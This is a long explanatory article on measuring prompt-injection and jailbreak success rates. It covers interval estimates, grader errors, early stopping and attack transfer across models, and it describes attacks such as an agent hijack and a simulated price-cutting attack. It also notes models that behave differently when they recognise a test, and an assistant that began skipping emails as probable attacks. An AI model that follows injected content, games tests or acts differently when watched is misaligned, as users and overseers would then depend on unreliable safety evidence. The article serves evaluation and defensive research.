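Five runs are too few to measure the attack's success rate precisely. Three successes in five give a 95% interval from about 15% to 95%, using the exact two-sided method, and four in five give 28% to 99%. If all three variants have the same underlying rate, the ten successes in 15 runs narrow the interval to 38% to 88%. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* led with success in "up to 80%" of attempts, which was four runs out of five. Rehberger was more careful and told readers that his results were "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", as The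 Next Web also reports.

About 90 runs would be enough to estimate the attack success rate to within ten percentage points. That estimate would be of little use to a defender, because even if each try has a 15% chance of success, an attacker with ten independent tries succeeds at least once about 80% of the time.

The runs also exposed a kind of failure that a success rate would not show. Willison points out that in a few of them, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security.

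Some commentators deny that this was a prompt injection. On August 30, Willison agreed with a reader who had argued that the model never follows an instruction from the attacker, and he now prefers to call it a "confused environment attack". If they are right, a developer could fairly leave the result out of a prompt injection rate. The result would not contradict a claim limited to prompt injection, but it would still contradict a claim that auto mode keeps hostile web content from harming the user, which is probably what most users want to know. Their view would also mean that a test made up only of hidden instructions could never have included this attack, however many scenarios it had.

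### What adaptive tests assume about the attacker

Adaptive tests give the attacker advantages that a developer might call unfair. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. Security researchers commonly assume this because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence, and they treat the effort required as a separate question. In BrowseSafe++, the program that explains each failure reads a record of what the agent did, which a criminal who plants a web page normally can't see. The 31% to 95% in that study therefore don't predict how often agents will fall for attacks in ordinary use.

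One result from Nasr and colleagues indicates that details of a defence help an automated search find attacks, but that the search can be strong without them. They tested the search against Llama 3.3 70B with MELON, a defence that looks for injections by running the agent a second time with a different request. The search succeeded on 76% of tasks with no information about the defence, and on 95% with its full details. Human attackers in the same project's public contest didn't know which defences they faced, if any. Together they broke all 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the automated search, which broke 69% of them. However, the human attackers could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live, which a criminal couldn't do.

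An attacker can sometimes get this feedback from a copy of the target. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of a vending machine run by an AI agent in its office, along with a close simulation of that agent. GPT-Red refined its attack on the simulation, then used it on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50. The objection that such feedback is unrealistic is therefore weaker for a product that anyone can install.

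Defenses held up better in a public challenge. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an email assistant on the agent software OpenClaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and invited strangers to extract a secret from it. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that about 6,000 attempts all failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% ceiling on the success rate would be 0.05%. Counting each of the 2,000 participants as a single attempt would raise it to 0.15%.

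These people could write whatever they liked, so the challenge was not a fixed set of attacks. It is good evidence that a capable model with short, plain instructions can withstand many casual attackers, and it counts against the idea that inventive attackers break every system 90% of the time. But it covers only one assistant and one secret. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, he says that most of the attacks were single attempts and that a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. The assistant had also begun to skip emails as probable attacks, which made it harder to trick but less useful, and he restarted it several times. Willison was impressed by the result, but thinks that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated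 attacker.

Around the 500th email, the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It had leaked nothing before then either, so nobody knows whether this changed its behaviour. But any test, including an adaptive one, can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the research site Failure First, warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes safety tests before release less reliable. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test attempts and resists every attack in them, but gives in to 5% of attacks when it believes the situation is real. The test would measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate, and more attempts would narrow the error bar without correcting the estimate. A test could also overstate the rate if the model takes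 less care because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake.

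## Grading mistakes, early stopping and selective reporting

Grading mistakes and attacks that never reach the model can bias a result in a way that more attempts don't correct, just as a model that recognises tests can. A tester who stops testing when the results happen to look good, or publishes only the best of many results, can also report a ceiling that is too low. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for any of these problems, because its formula assumes that every recorded result is correct and every test was planned in advance.

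### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it records as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it records as failures. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. If attacks really succeed at a rate *p*, the recorded rate combines the successes that the grader caught with the failures that it got wrong:

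recorded rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is zero when the grader is as likely to record a success for a failed attack as for a successful one. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that such a measurement contains no information about the true rate.

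Suppose attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 attempts there are 20 real successes. The grader records 16 of them and also mistakes about 100 of the 9,980 failures for successes. The recorded rate is 1.16%, nearly six times the true rate, and 86% of the recorded successes are mistakes. Even if the grader caught all 20 real successes, 83% of the recorded successes would be mistakes.

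If a test records no successful attacks, the grader raised no false alarms, so the main worry is that it missed real successes. If it catches only 80% of successes, the ceiling on the success rate for 0 of 720 rises from 0.415% to 0.415% / 0.8 = 0.52%. A record of zero is also good evidence that false alarms are rare, because a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of failed attacks would have only about a 0.07% chance of flagging none in 720.

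That adjustment requires a sensitivity above zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check failed none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the model that read the transcripts wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the check failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule, so the notes did not affect the result. The check's sensitivity to these defects was apparently close to zero, so no correction can recover a defect rate from its results.

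### Uncertainty in the hand-labelled sample

Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of attempts, and a small sample can make the corrected rate almost useless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. If R is the recorded rate in *n* attempts, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and people have labelled m₀ failures and m₁ successes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

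[ R(1 − R)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

In the example with 10,000 attempts, suppose the tester estimated the specificity from 300 labelled failures and the sensitivity from 20 labelled successes. The corrected rate is 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.74 percentage points. About 97% of the variance comes from the 300 labelled failures, so more attempts would barely reduce it. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a few cases of each kind first, then labelling more of whichever kind narrows the interval most, which is failures when successes are rare.

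When there are few recorded successes, it is easier to have a person check them all. Checking all 116 here removes the false alarms without any estimate of specificity. Missed successes are harder to find because there are only four among the other 9,884 attempts. Someone picking those transcripts at random would need to read about 2,500 to find one.

Measuring sensitivity on attacks known to have worked is more practical, such as the roughly 137 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. If a grader caught 16 of 20 known successes, the ceiling for 0 of 720 would be about 0.9%. If it caught 160 of 200, the ceiling would be about 0.7%. These figures split the 5% risk of error equally between the test and the labelled sample. Both are above the 0.52% ceiling that applies when the tester knows the sensitivity is exactly 80%.

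Using one model's successes to correct another model's result works only if the grader is equally accurate on both, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes explicit. A mismatch between the labelled sample and the test can produce impossible numbers. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100% because the correction came from harder cases than those it was applied to. Too few labels can also produce impossible numbers. For one dataset, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

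### Graders that disagree about jailbreaks

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of grader can matter. They ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One grader, a keyword search, counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Another, a language model, checked whether the reply gave specific and convincing help.

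Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic worked 96.0% of the time according to the keyword search, and 2.7% according to the grading model. It was the most effective of the eight methods by the first measure and the least effective by the second. For one of the target models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

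The third grader, a trained classifier, was not consistently stricter or more lenient than the model. It recorded no successes for a method based on fictional scenes, while the model recorded 56 in 150. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement alone does not show which grader is wrong, and they did not check the model's grades against independent labels.

If a tester counts a request or scenario as broken after one success, each additional attempt raises the chance that a false alarm will decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a 1% false-alarm rate and 50 independent tries per request, a tester would count 39.5% of requests as broken even if no attack worked. In a test with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, like the one in the Opus 5 system card, a 0.1% rate would lead the tester to wrongly count about seven scenarios as broken.

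A panel of graders can remove some of these mistakes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with thousands of harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. A fast scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Franco first had three other models recheck them, but one of the three confirmed 99% to 100% of them, so its vote added almost no information. The current version uses five models from different developers and counts a success only if at least four agree. The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes, depending on the target and the attack.

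Franco also published the results for other voting rules, using the two kinds of attack that all three models faced:

| Model | One vote needed | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 reverses when the rule changes from two votes to three. With about 15,700 attempts on each model, the sampling error on these rates is less than half a percentage point, far smaller than the effect of the voting rule.

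The panel saw only what the first scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover missed successes. If a scorer catches 80% of real successes and a panel upholds 80% of those, together they catch 64%. Franco therefore describes the published rates as lower bounds. That description also depends on the panel making few false alarms itself, which nobody has checked by hand at scale.

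Human labels can be wrong too. Franco found that about a fifth of a small sample of confirmed cases opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and then supplied the harmful content. A person who read only the openings would have marked many of these as failed attacks.

### Attacks that never reached the model

An agent cannot obey an injection it never reads. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) tested four small open models on tasks from AgentDojo and checked whether the planted text appeared in anything the agent had read. The text appeared in 1,089 of 2,592 runs, or 42%. If the same share applied to a test in which all 720 attacks failed, only about 302 of them would have tested the model's resistance, and the ceiling on the attack success rate would be 1.0% instead of 0.42%.

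Whether to count runs in which the model never read the injection depends on the claim. A claim about the whole product can include them, because an agent that rarely opens the wrong file is safer in ordinary use, but a claim that the model resists injections it reads can count only the runs in which it read one. Some of Trajectory Labs' injections evidently reached GPT-5.6 Sol, but a Claude model might open different pages, and Anthropic's announcement does not report how many attempts exposed each model to the attack.

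An agent that can't do its job will also seem secure. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turned ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests and tried eight defences. With one defence, CaMeL, no attack succeeded on a set of command-line tasks, but the agent completed none of those tasks when there was no attack.

Empty replies create a similar problem in Franco's study. The strongest attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. But across the two kinds of attack in the voting table, Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that did get a reply, the strongest attack succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Withholding a reply does protect against misuse, so the 5.0% is a fair measure of how often the attack worked, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic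 made Fable 5 less likely to withhold replies.

Faulty tests can also record false successes. If the attacker's goal is something the agent would have done anyway, every run counts as a success. Wang and colleagues discard any attack whose success condition already holds in a run without the injection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) instead runs the model on the same documents without the injection and subtracts the rate of unwanted behaviour in those runs.

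In other cases, the attacker's text changes the task. If someone replaces the payee on an invoice, an agent that pays the new payee is following the invoice as the user asked. *What Counts as the Same Task?* found that a loose rule for acceptable edits made the small model Mistral look vulnerable on all 64 tasks in one test. On 38 of them, every successful attack used an edit that had changed the task.

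### Testing until the result is clean

If attacks succeed 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who runs the whole test ten times has a much better chance of getting at least one clean run:

1 − (1 − 0.049)^10 ≈ 40%

If the tester publishes only that run, readers can't distinguish it from an honest test. A tester could also restart the count after each success. Getting 300 failed attacks in a row would then take about 1,940 attempts on average, and the tester would discard about 19 successes.

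Developers may have a good reason to rerun a test, such as having changed the model after a failure. The new version needs a separate count, but if none of the changes helped, ten rounds still give a 40% chance of at least one clean round. A developer who plans up to ten rounds can limit the total risk to 5% by allowing 0.5% for each. To support a ceiling of 1%, each round then needs 528 clean attempts instead of 299.

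Stopping at the first success distorts the estimate in the other direction. If the first success comes on attempt *n*, the observed rate is 1/*n*. When the true rate is 1%, the observed rate averages about 4.7%, because early successes produce very high estimates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that testers choose the number of attempts before the test and report what they do when an attack succeeds early.

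### Stopping rules that allow repeated looks

Checking the results during a test does no harm if the tester's plan allows for it. In the plain 299-attempt test, the tester can look after every attempt, provided that one success means the model has failed. The risk of wrongly passing a model rises if the tester responds to a success by extending the test. Suppose the tester accepts no successes in 299 attempts, but otherwise extends the test and accepts one in 473, or failing that, two in 628. Each of these results supports a 1% ceiling by itself, but a model with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three points. With unlimited extensions, it would eventually pass.

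A sequential test controls this risk, whenever the tester stops. The best-known version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two possible rates, such as 1% and 0.1%. The tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each attempt:

- If the attack fails, multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- If the attack succeeds, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

When the score reaches 20, the tester can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If the true rate is 1%, the score's expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs, like a gambler's expected fortune in a fair game. The chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20, so the test wrongly passes such a model at most 5% of the time. A run with no successes reaches 20 after 332 attempts, only 33 more than the fixed test needs. A success doesn't end the test, but the tester needs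 about 254 more failed attempts to make up for it.

A confidence sequence extends this idea to intervals. *Universal Inference* (2019) defines it as an infinite sequence of intervals that are all valid at the same time, so the tester can stop at any point, even one chosen after seeing the data. An ordinary interval has its stated confidence only if the number of tests was fixed in advance, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) traces confidence sequences to Herbert Robbins and his collaborators.

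One simple construction divides the allowed error δ among all possible stopping points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the following version, in which the interval after *n* tests extends b_n on either side of the observed rate:

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²), b_n = √[ ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) ]

The shares δ_n add up to δ, so the chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong is at most δ. But the formula for b_n allows for as much variation as a rate near 50% would have, which makes the intervals very wide for rare events. The table compares the resulting ceiling with other 95% ceilings after 720 attempts without a success.

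| Method | Ceiling | Valid at any stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, number of attempts fixed in advance | 0.42% | No |
| Wald's score, with 0.1% as the lower rate | 0.51% | Yes |
| Exact bound using δ_n in place of 5% | 2.3% | Yes |
| Observed rate plus b_n | 11% | Yes |

Wald's score does well here because the tester chose a lower rate close to the one observed in the test. Like the other methods, it requires independent attempts, so a test that repeats scenarios should treat each scenario as one unit.

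None of these methods stops a test merely because the estimate has settled, which Broadwater suggested testers could do. The model in Broadwater's calibration study failed about 5% to 8% of the time, so 50 runs would usually include a few failures. But at a failure rate of 0.1%, 50 runs of a prompt contain no failure 95% of the time. The estimate then stays at zero from the first run and seems to have settled immediately. For rare failures, a tester should stop when an upper bound on the failure rate, valid under repeated checks, falls below a target chosen in advance.

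### Choosing the best of many results

Trying many configurations creates the same problem as trying many runs. If a developer tests 20 configurations 300 times each, and attacks succeed 1% of the time against all of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one configuration will show no successful attacks. The developer may then sincerely believe that this configuration is better than the others.

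The standard remedy, the Bonferroni adjustment, divides the 5% risk by the number of configurations. Supporting a 1% ceiling for the best of 20 configurations then requires 597 clean attempts on that configuration instead of 299, and for the best of 1,000 it requires 986. The number of attempts needed grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of configurations.

The same adjustment applies to choices about the grader. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built a grader that gives no verdict when its confidence is below a threshold. They searched many pairs of thresholds for the one that let the grader judge the most cases at an acceptable error rate. An exact bound holds for a pair chosen in advance, so they also reported a more cautious result that divides the allowed risk by the number of pairs.

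Retesting the best configuration on new attacks often takes fewer attempts than making the adjustment. The developer can run each of the 20 configurations 300 times, pick the best, and run it another 300 times, for a total of 6,300 attempts. The adjustment requires 597 attempts per configuration, or 11,940 in total. Only the 300 retest attempts count towards the claim. If the best configuration fails the retest, the developer can't move on to the runner-up without adjusting for the extra try.

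### The Apollo Research pilot

New attacks matter even more when a developer has used the old ones to improve a safeguard, because blocking the old attacks may show only that the safeguard now recognises them. In a two-week pilot on auto mode, Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of its synthetic attacks that had got past the classifier, along with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the classifier on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

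On the held-out set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the only cause were variation in the classifier's verdicts between runs, the numbers of newly caught and newly missed attacks would be about equal. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks, it newly caught about 6% of the whole set and newly missed about 1.8%. That difference is good evidence of an improvement, unless the set was very small.

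Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure combines the held-out attacks with the shared ones, which Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the held-out miss rate also started at 12%, the held-out results imply that it fell to about 8%, so including the shared attacks may not have improved the combined figure much. But the held-out starting rate could have been different. Anthropic didn't publish separate rates or the size of either set, so readers can't check this or calculate a confidence interval.

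The overall fall in the miss rate doesn't show that the classifier also began missing some attacks it used to catch. Catching half of the attacks it had missed while losing 2% of those it had caught lowers the miss rate only if the classifier originally missed more than about 4% of attacks. On a set where it originally missed 2%, the change would raise the miss rate to about 3%.

Whether a monitor has missed a risky change depends on when it was supposed to act. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) discusses whether a monitor should act when an agent introduces the change or wait until the agent executes or publishes it. A monitor designed to wait would score worse if the grader counted waiting as a miss, even if it prevented the same harm as one that acted immediately.

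Apollo plans to run more campaigns when developers release new monitors or when the risk from models rises. Each campaign will need new held-out attacks if the developer has learned enough from the last set to tune a classifier against it, or has used the results from that set to choose between versions.

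## Whether a result carries over to another model, version or configuration

A test that avoids these mistakes gives a sound result for one configuration on one date. Readers usually want to apply that result to something else, such as next month's version, the same model in another product, or a cheaper model from the same company.

### What can change under one product name

A product can keep its name while its developer changes almost everything a tester would have recorded. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models. Several of these examples come from their work:

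- Snapshot: DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.
- Reasoning mode: a user or developer can switch extended reasoning on or off, or change how much of it the model does.
- System prompt: users of xAI's Grok on the platform X received a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, recount.
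- Tools: an agent that gains the ability to send email also gains a way to leak what it reads.
- Safeguards: Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to GPT-5 models by default, and OpenAI's own service does not have that filter.
- Hosting: two companies can run the same open model at different numerical precision. Together AI publishes the precision it uses for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Groq does not.

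Some products also mix models. When certain classifiers flag a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic found that this combination scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of alignment, but considers it safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

Customers can't easily check which configuration they are getting. Seven of the nine developers publish safety results with numbers, but Abraham and Bucknall found none that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. For example, programmers call dated snapshots of GPT-5, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" without specifying which snapshot produced them. Anthropic came closest, by naming a fixed snapshot that customers can call. The hosting company Replicate shows that a stronger link is possible. It labels each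 model with a hash, a code computed from the model's contents, which a tester can record and look for later.

### The same attacks under different settings

Anthropic's browser test for the Opus 5 system card shows how much changing the model or a setting can affect the result. Professional attackers wrote injections for 129 scenarios, and Anthropic made ten attempts at each scenario in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. It chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the injection, and a program checked whether the attack had succeeded.

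| Model | Extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.8% | 60 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | On | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 3.70% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 4.30% | 15 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |
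| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 1.01% | 7 | 0% |

All four models come from one company, yet with reasoning on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5's good result in the coding test would not have predicted this. In that test, 0.45% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.56% against Opus 5, but in the browser the rate for Mythos 5 was eight times the rate for Opus 5.

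For Opus 4.8, reasoning nearly doubled the attack success rate in the browser. In coding, it lowered the rate from 17.44% to 7.03%. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, even if each scenario is counted only once. Anthropic does not explain the reversal, and the two tests differed in their attacks as well as their tasks. A developer who had tested only the coding agent might have turned reasoning on for the browser agent as a precaution and made the browser agent easier to attack.

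The last column is much better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs comparison, in which only about two attacks succeeded without it. Here about 383 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against the unguarded Mythos 5, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But auto mode also hides the differences between models. Someone who saw only the last column could not tell Mythos 5 from Sonnet 5, and would not know that attacks might succeed if a product used Mythos 5 without auto mode.

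The table also omits a configuration that some customers use, Claude Cowork with auto mode off. This configuration has no auto-mode classifier but still runs injection probes, which Anthropic removed to measure the models alone.

### Transfer of attacks and transfer of resistance

If an attack written for one model succeeds against a second, the second model is vulnerable to it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the second model is safe. Suppose half of the attacks written specifically for a model would succeed, but only 2% of attacks borrowed from other models would. A borrowed attack fails 98% of the time against this model and 100% of the time against one that nobody can break, so a single failure barely helps to tell them apart. Even 100 independent borrowed attacks would all fail against the vulnerable model about 13% of the time.

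A Gray Swan competition produced the same pattern with real attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios in the main results, participants broke 13 against Opus 4.5 and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

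Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. Attacks that had broken a resistant model often worked on others. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken weak models seldom worked on strong ones. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5.

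A tester who had only the Qwen attacks would therefore have reported no successful attacks on Opus 4.5, although participants in the same competition had broken it in 13 scenarios. The average success rate also depends on which models the attacks came from. Across the whole collection, 2.5% of attacks worked on Opus 4.5, but most of the collection came from weaker models. Attacks from Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time.

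Many attacks failed when rerun on the models they had already broken, which makes the transfer rates look even higher by comparison. Of the attacks that had broken Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attack that had broken Opus 4.5 may therefore have worked about as well on some other models as on Opus 4.5 itself. Each attack ran only once per model, so these rates describe collections of attacks much better than individual ones.

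Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and they did not spread their effort evenly. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Anyone could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. However, participants saw the models under random names, most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often on models with more attackers. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the ranking mostly reflects the models, which seems right for gaps as large as that between success rates of 0.5% and 8.5%. It would be unwise to rely on the order of two models a few tenths of a percentage point apart.

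These findings make the Trajectory Labs result somewhat more impressive, because attacks that succeed against a fairly resistant model, such as Claude Opus 4.7, are the most likely to work on other models. But the result does not show how Opus 5 would do against a search for attacks aimed specifically at it.

The coding test in the Opus 5 system card has the same weakness, because Anthropic used an attacker trained on earlier models. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimised its attacks directly on the test cases. With reasoning on, those attacks still succeeded far less often against Opus 5 (0.54%) than against Opus 4.8 (7.14%), so outdated attacks are unlikely to explain all of the improvement in coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the Gray Swan benchmark has the opposite bias, because participants developed the benchmark's attacks against that model. Anthropic therefore warns against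 comparing its result with the others.

Resistance carries over to some extent within a family of models. In the competition, a model's family and training seemed to matter more than its ability. The correlation between scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and attack success was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. But models in the same family can differ widely. In the Gray Swan benchmark results that Anthropic published in July, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. A family's record is a reasonable first guess about a new member, but that member still needs to be tested.

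### Checking whether the model is still the same

A customer might want to know whether anything has changed before asking whether an old result still applies. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in 2022 work that a third of the machine-learning services they tested had shifted significantly. The same three researchers compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks in a 2023 study. OpenAI had labelled those versions as different, so the study is evidence that behaviour changes between versions, but it can't show how often a model changes under a fixed name.

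Repeating whole benchmarks is also expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper check, which uses the probabilities behind a single token:

1. Send the service the letter "x" many times and ask for one token of reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens.
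2. Repeat this later, and average each token's log probability within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the individual replies between the two periods many times, recalculating the average difference each time.

If the shuffled replies rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, the service has probably changed. In symbols, with ā as a token's average log probability in each period and n as the number of tokens, the measure is

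S = (1/n) × Σ |ā_before − ā_after|

The shuffling is necessary because log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, for the same reasons that replies vary at a temperature of zero. In trials on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking one service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $332 for a method based on 100 algebra questions.

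Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from ten companies every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a specific change, but Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. Open models accounted for 34 of the 37, even though a customer might expect a model with public weights to stay the same.

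OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their rate of change is about 0.43 changes per service per year, which is half the average rate but well above zero. The sample did not include Claude models.

The method works only when a service reveals log probabilities. Of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, 23% did. A dishonest host could also recognise unusual test queries and send only those to the advertised model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers hosts that randomly mix replies from the advertised model and a substitute.

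*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a statistical test in which "no change" is the default, so failing to find a change does not prove that there was none. Even a perfect identity test would not measure safety. The test might detect one step of extra training that had no effect on resistance to injections, while weakening the auto-mode classifier, which acts on an agent's commands, would not change the first token after "x". A detected change is a good reason to repeat the safety test. The safety test is also worth repeating when no change is detected but a safeguard might have changed.

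### Retesting on the same scenarios

A tester who has kept the old scenarios can run them on both versions and compare the results pair by pair. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift, the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome from the old one:

D = probability that the old outcome ≠ the new outcome

Two runs of a language model sometimes disagree even when nothing has changed. If attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in a scenario, two runs of the same version disagree 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 = 13.9% of the time. The tester should therefore compare the old version with itself first.

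Differences between models on individual scenarios can also cancel out in the totals. In the browser test with reasoning on, the attackers broke 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5. Anthropic's table doesn't show whether all 11 were among the 81. If Opus 4.8 had withstood some of them, a company whose agent does work resembling one of those scenarios would be worse off after upgrading.

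*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers run such checks themselves. They would write down rules for acceptable behaviour, such as a requirement that login code pass its security tests, and treat a model update like any other change to software they depend on. This makes sense because customers know which tools and instructions their agents have. The old scenarios can become less useful, though, especially if the developer has trained on them, so RADE also recommends a new set for each update.

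A paired test often has to show that the new version is no worse than the old one. In a non-inferiority test, the tester sets a margin in advance and passes the new version only if the 95% upper bound on the increase in its attack success rate is below that margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, since short tests usually miss real differences.

Suppose attackers break 15 of 129 scenarios on the old version and 13 on the new one, with ten in common. Five broke only on the old version and three only on the new one. Writing b for the three, c for the five and n for the 129, the standard error of the difference is

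√[ (b + c) − (b − c)²/n ] / n ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The observed change is −1.6 points, so the upper bound on the increase is −1.6 + 1.645 × 2.2, or about 2.0 points. The new version would pass with a margin of three points but fail with a margin of one. If the tester had used different scenarios for each version and got the same totals, the upper bound would have been about 4.8 points.

Small margins require large tests. If attacks on both versions succeed 0.5% of the time, an unpaired test with an 80% chance of passing needs about this many independent attempts on each:

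n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

That is about 2,460 for a margin of half a percentage point and about 61,000 for a tenth of a point.

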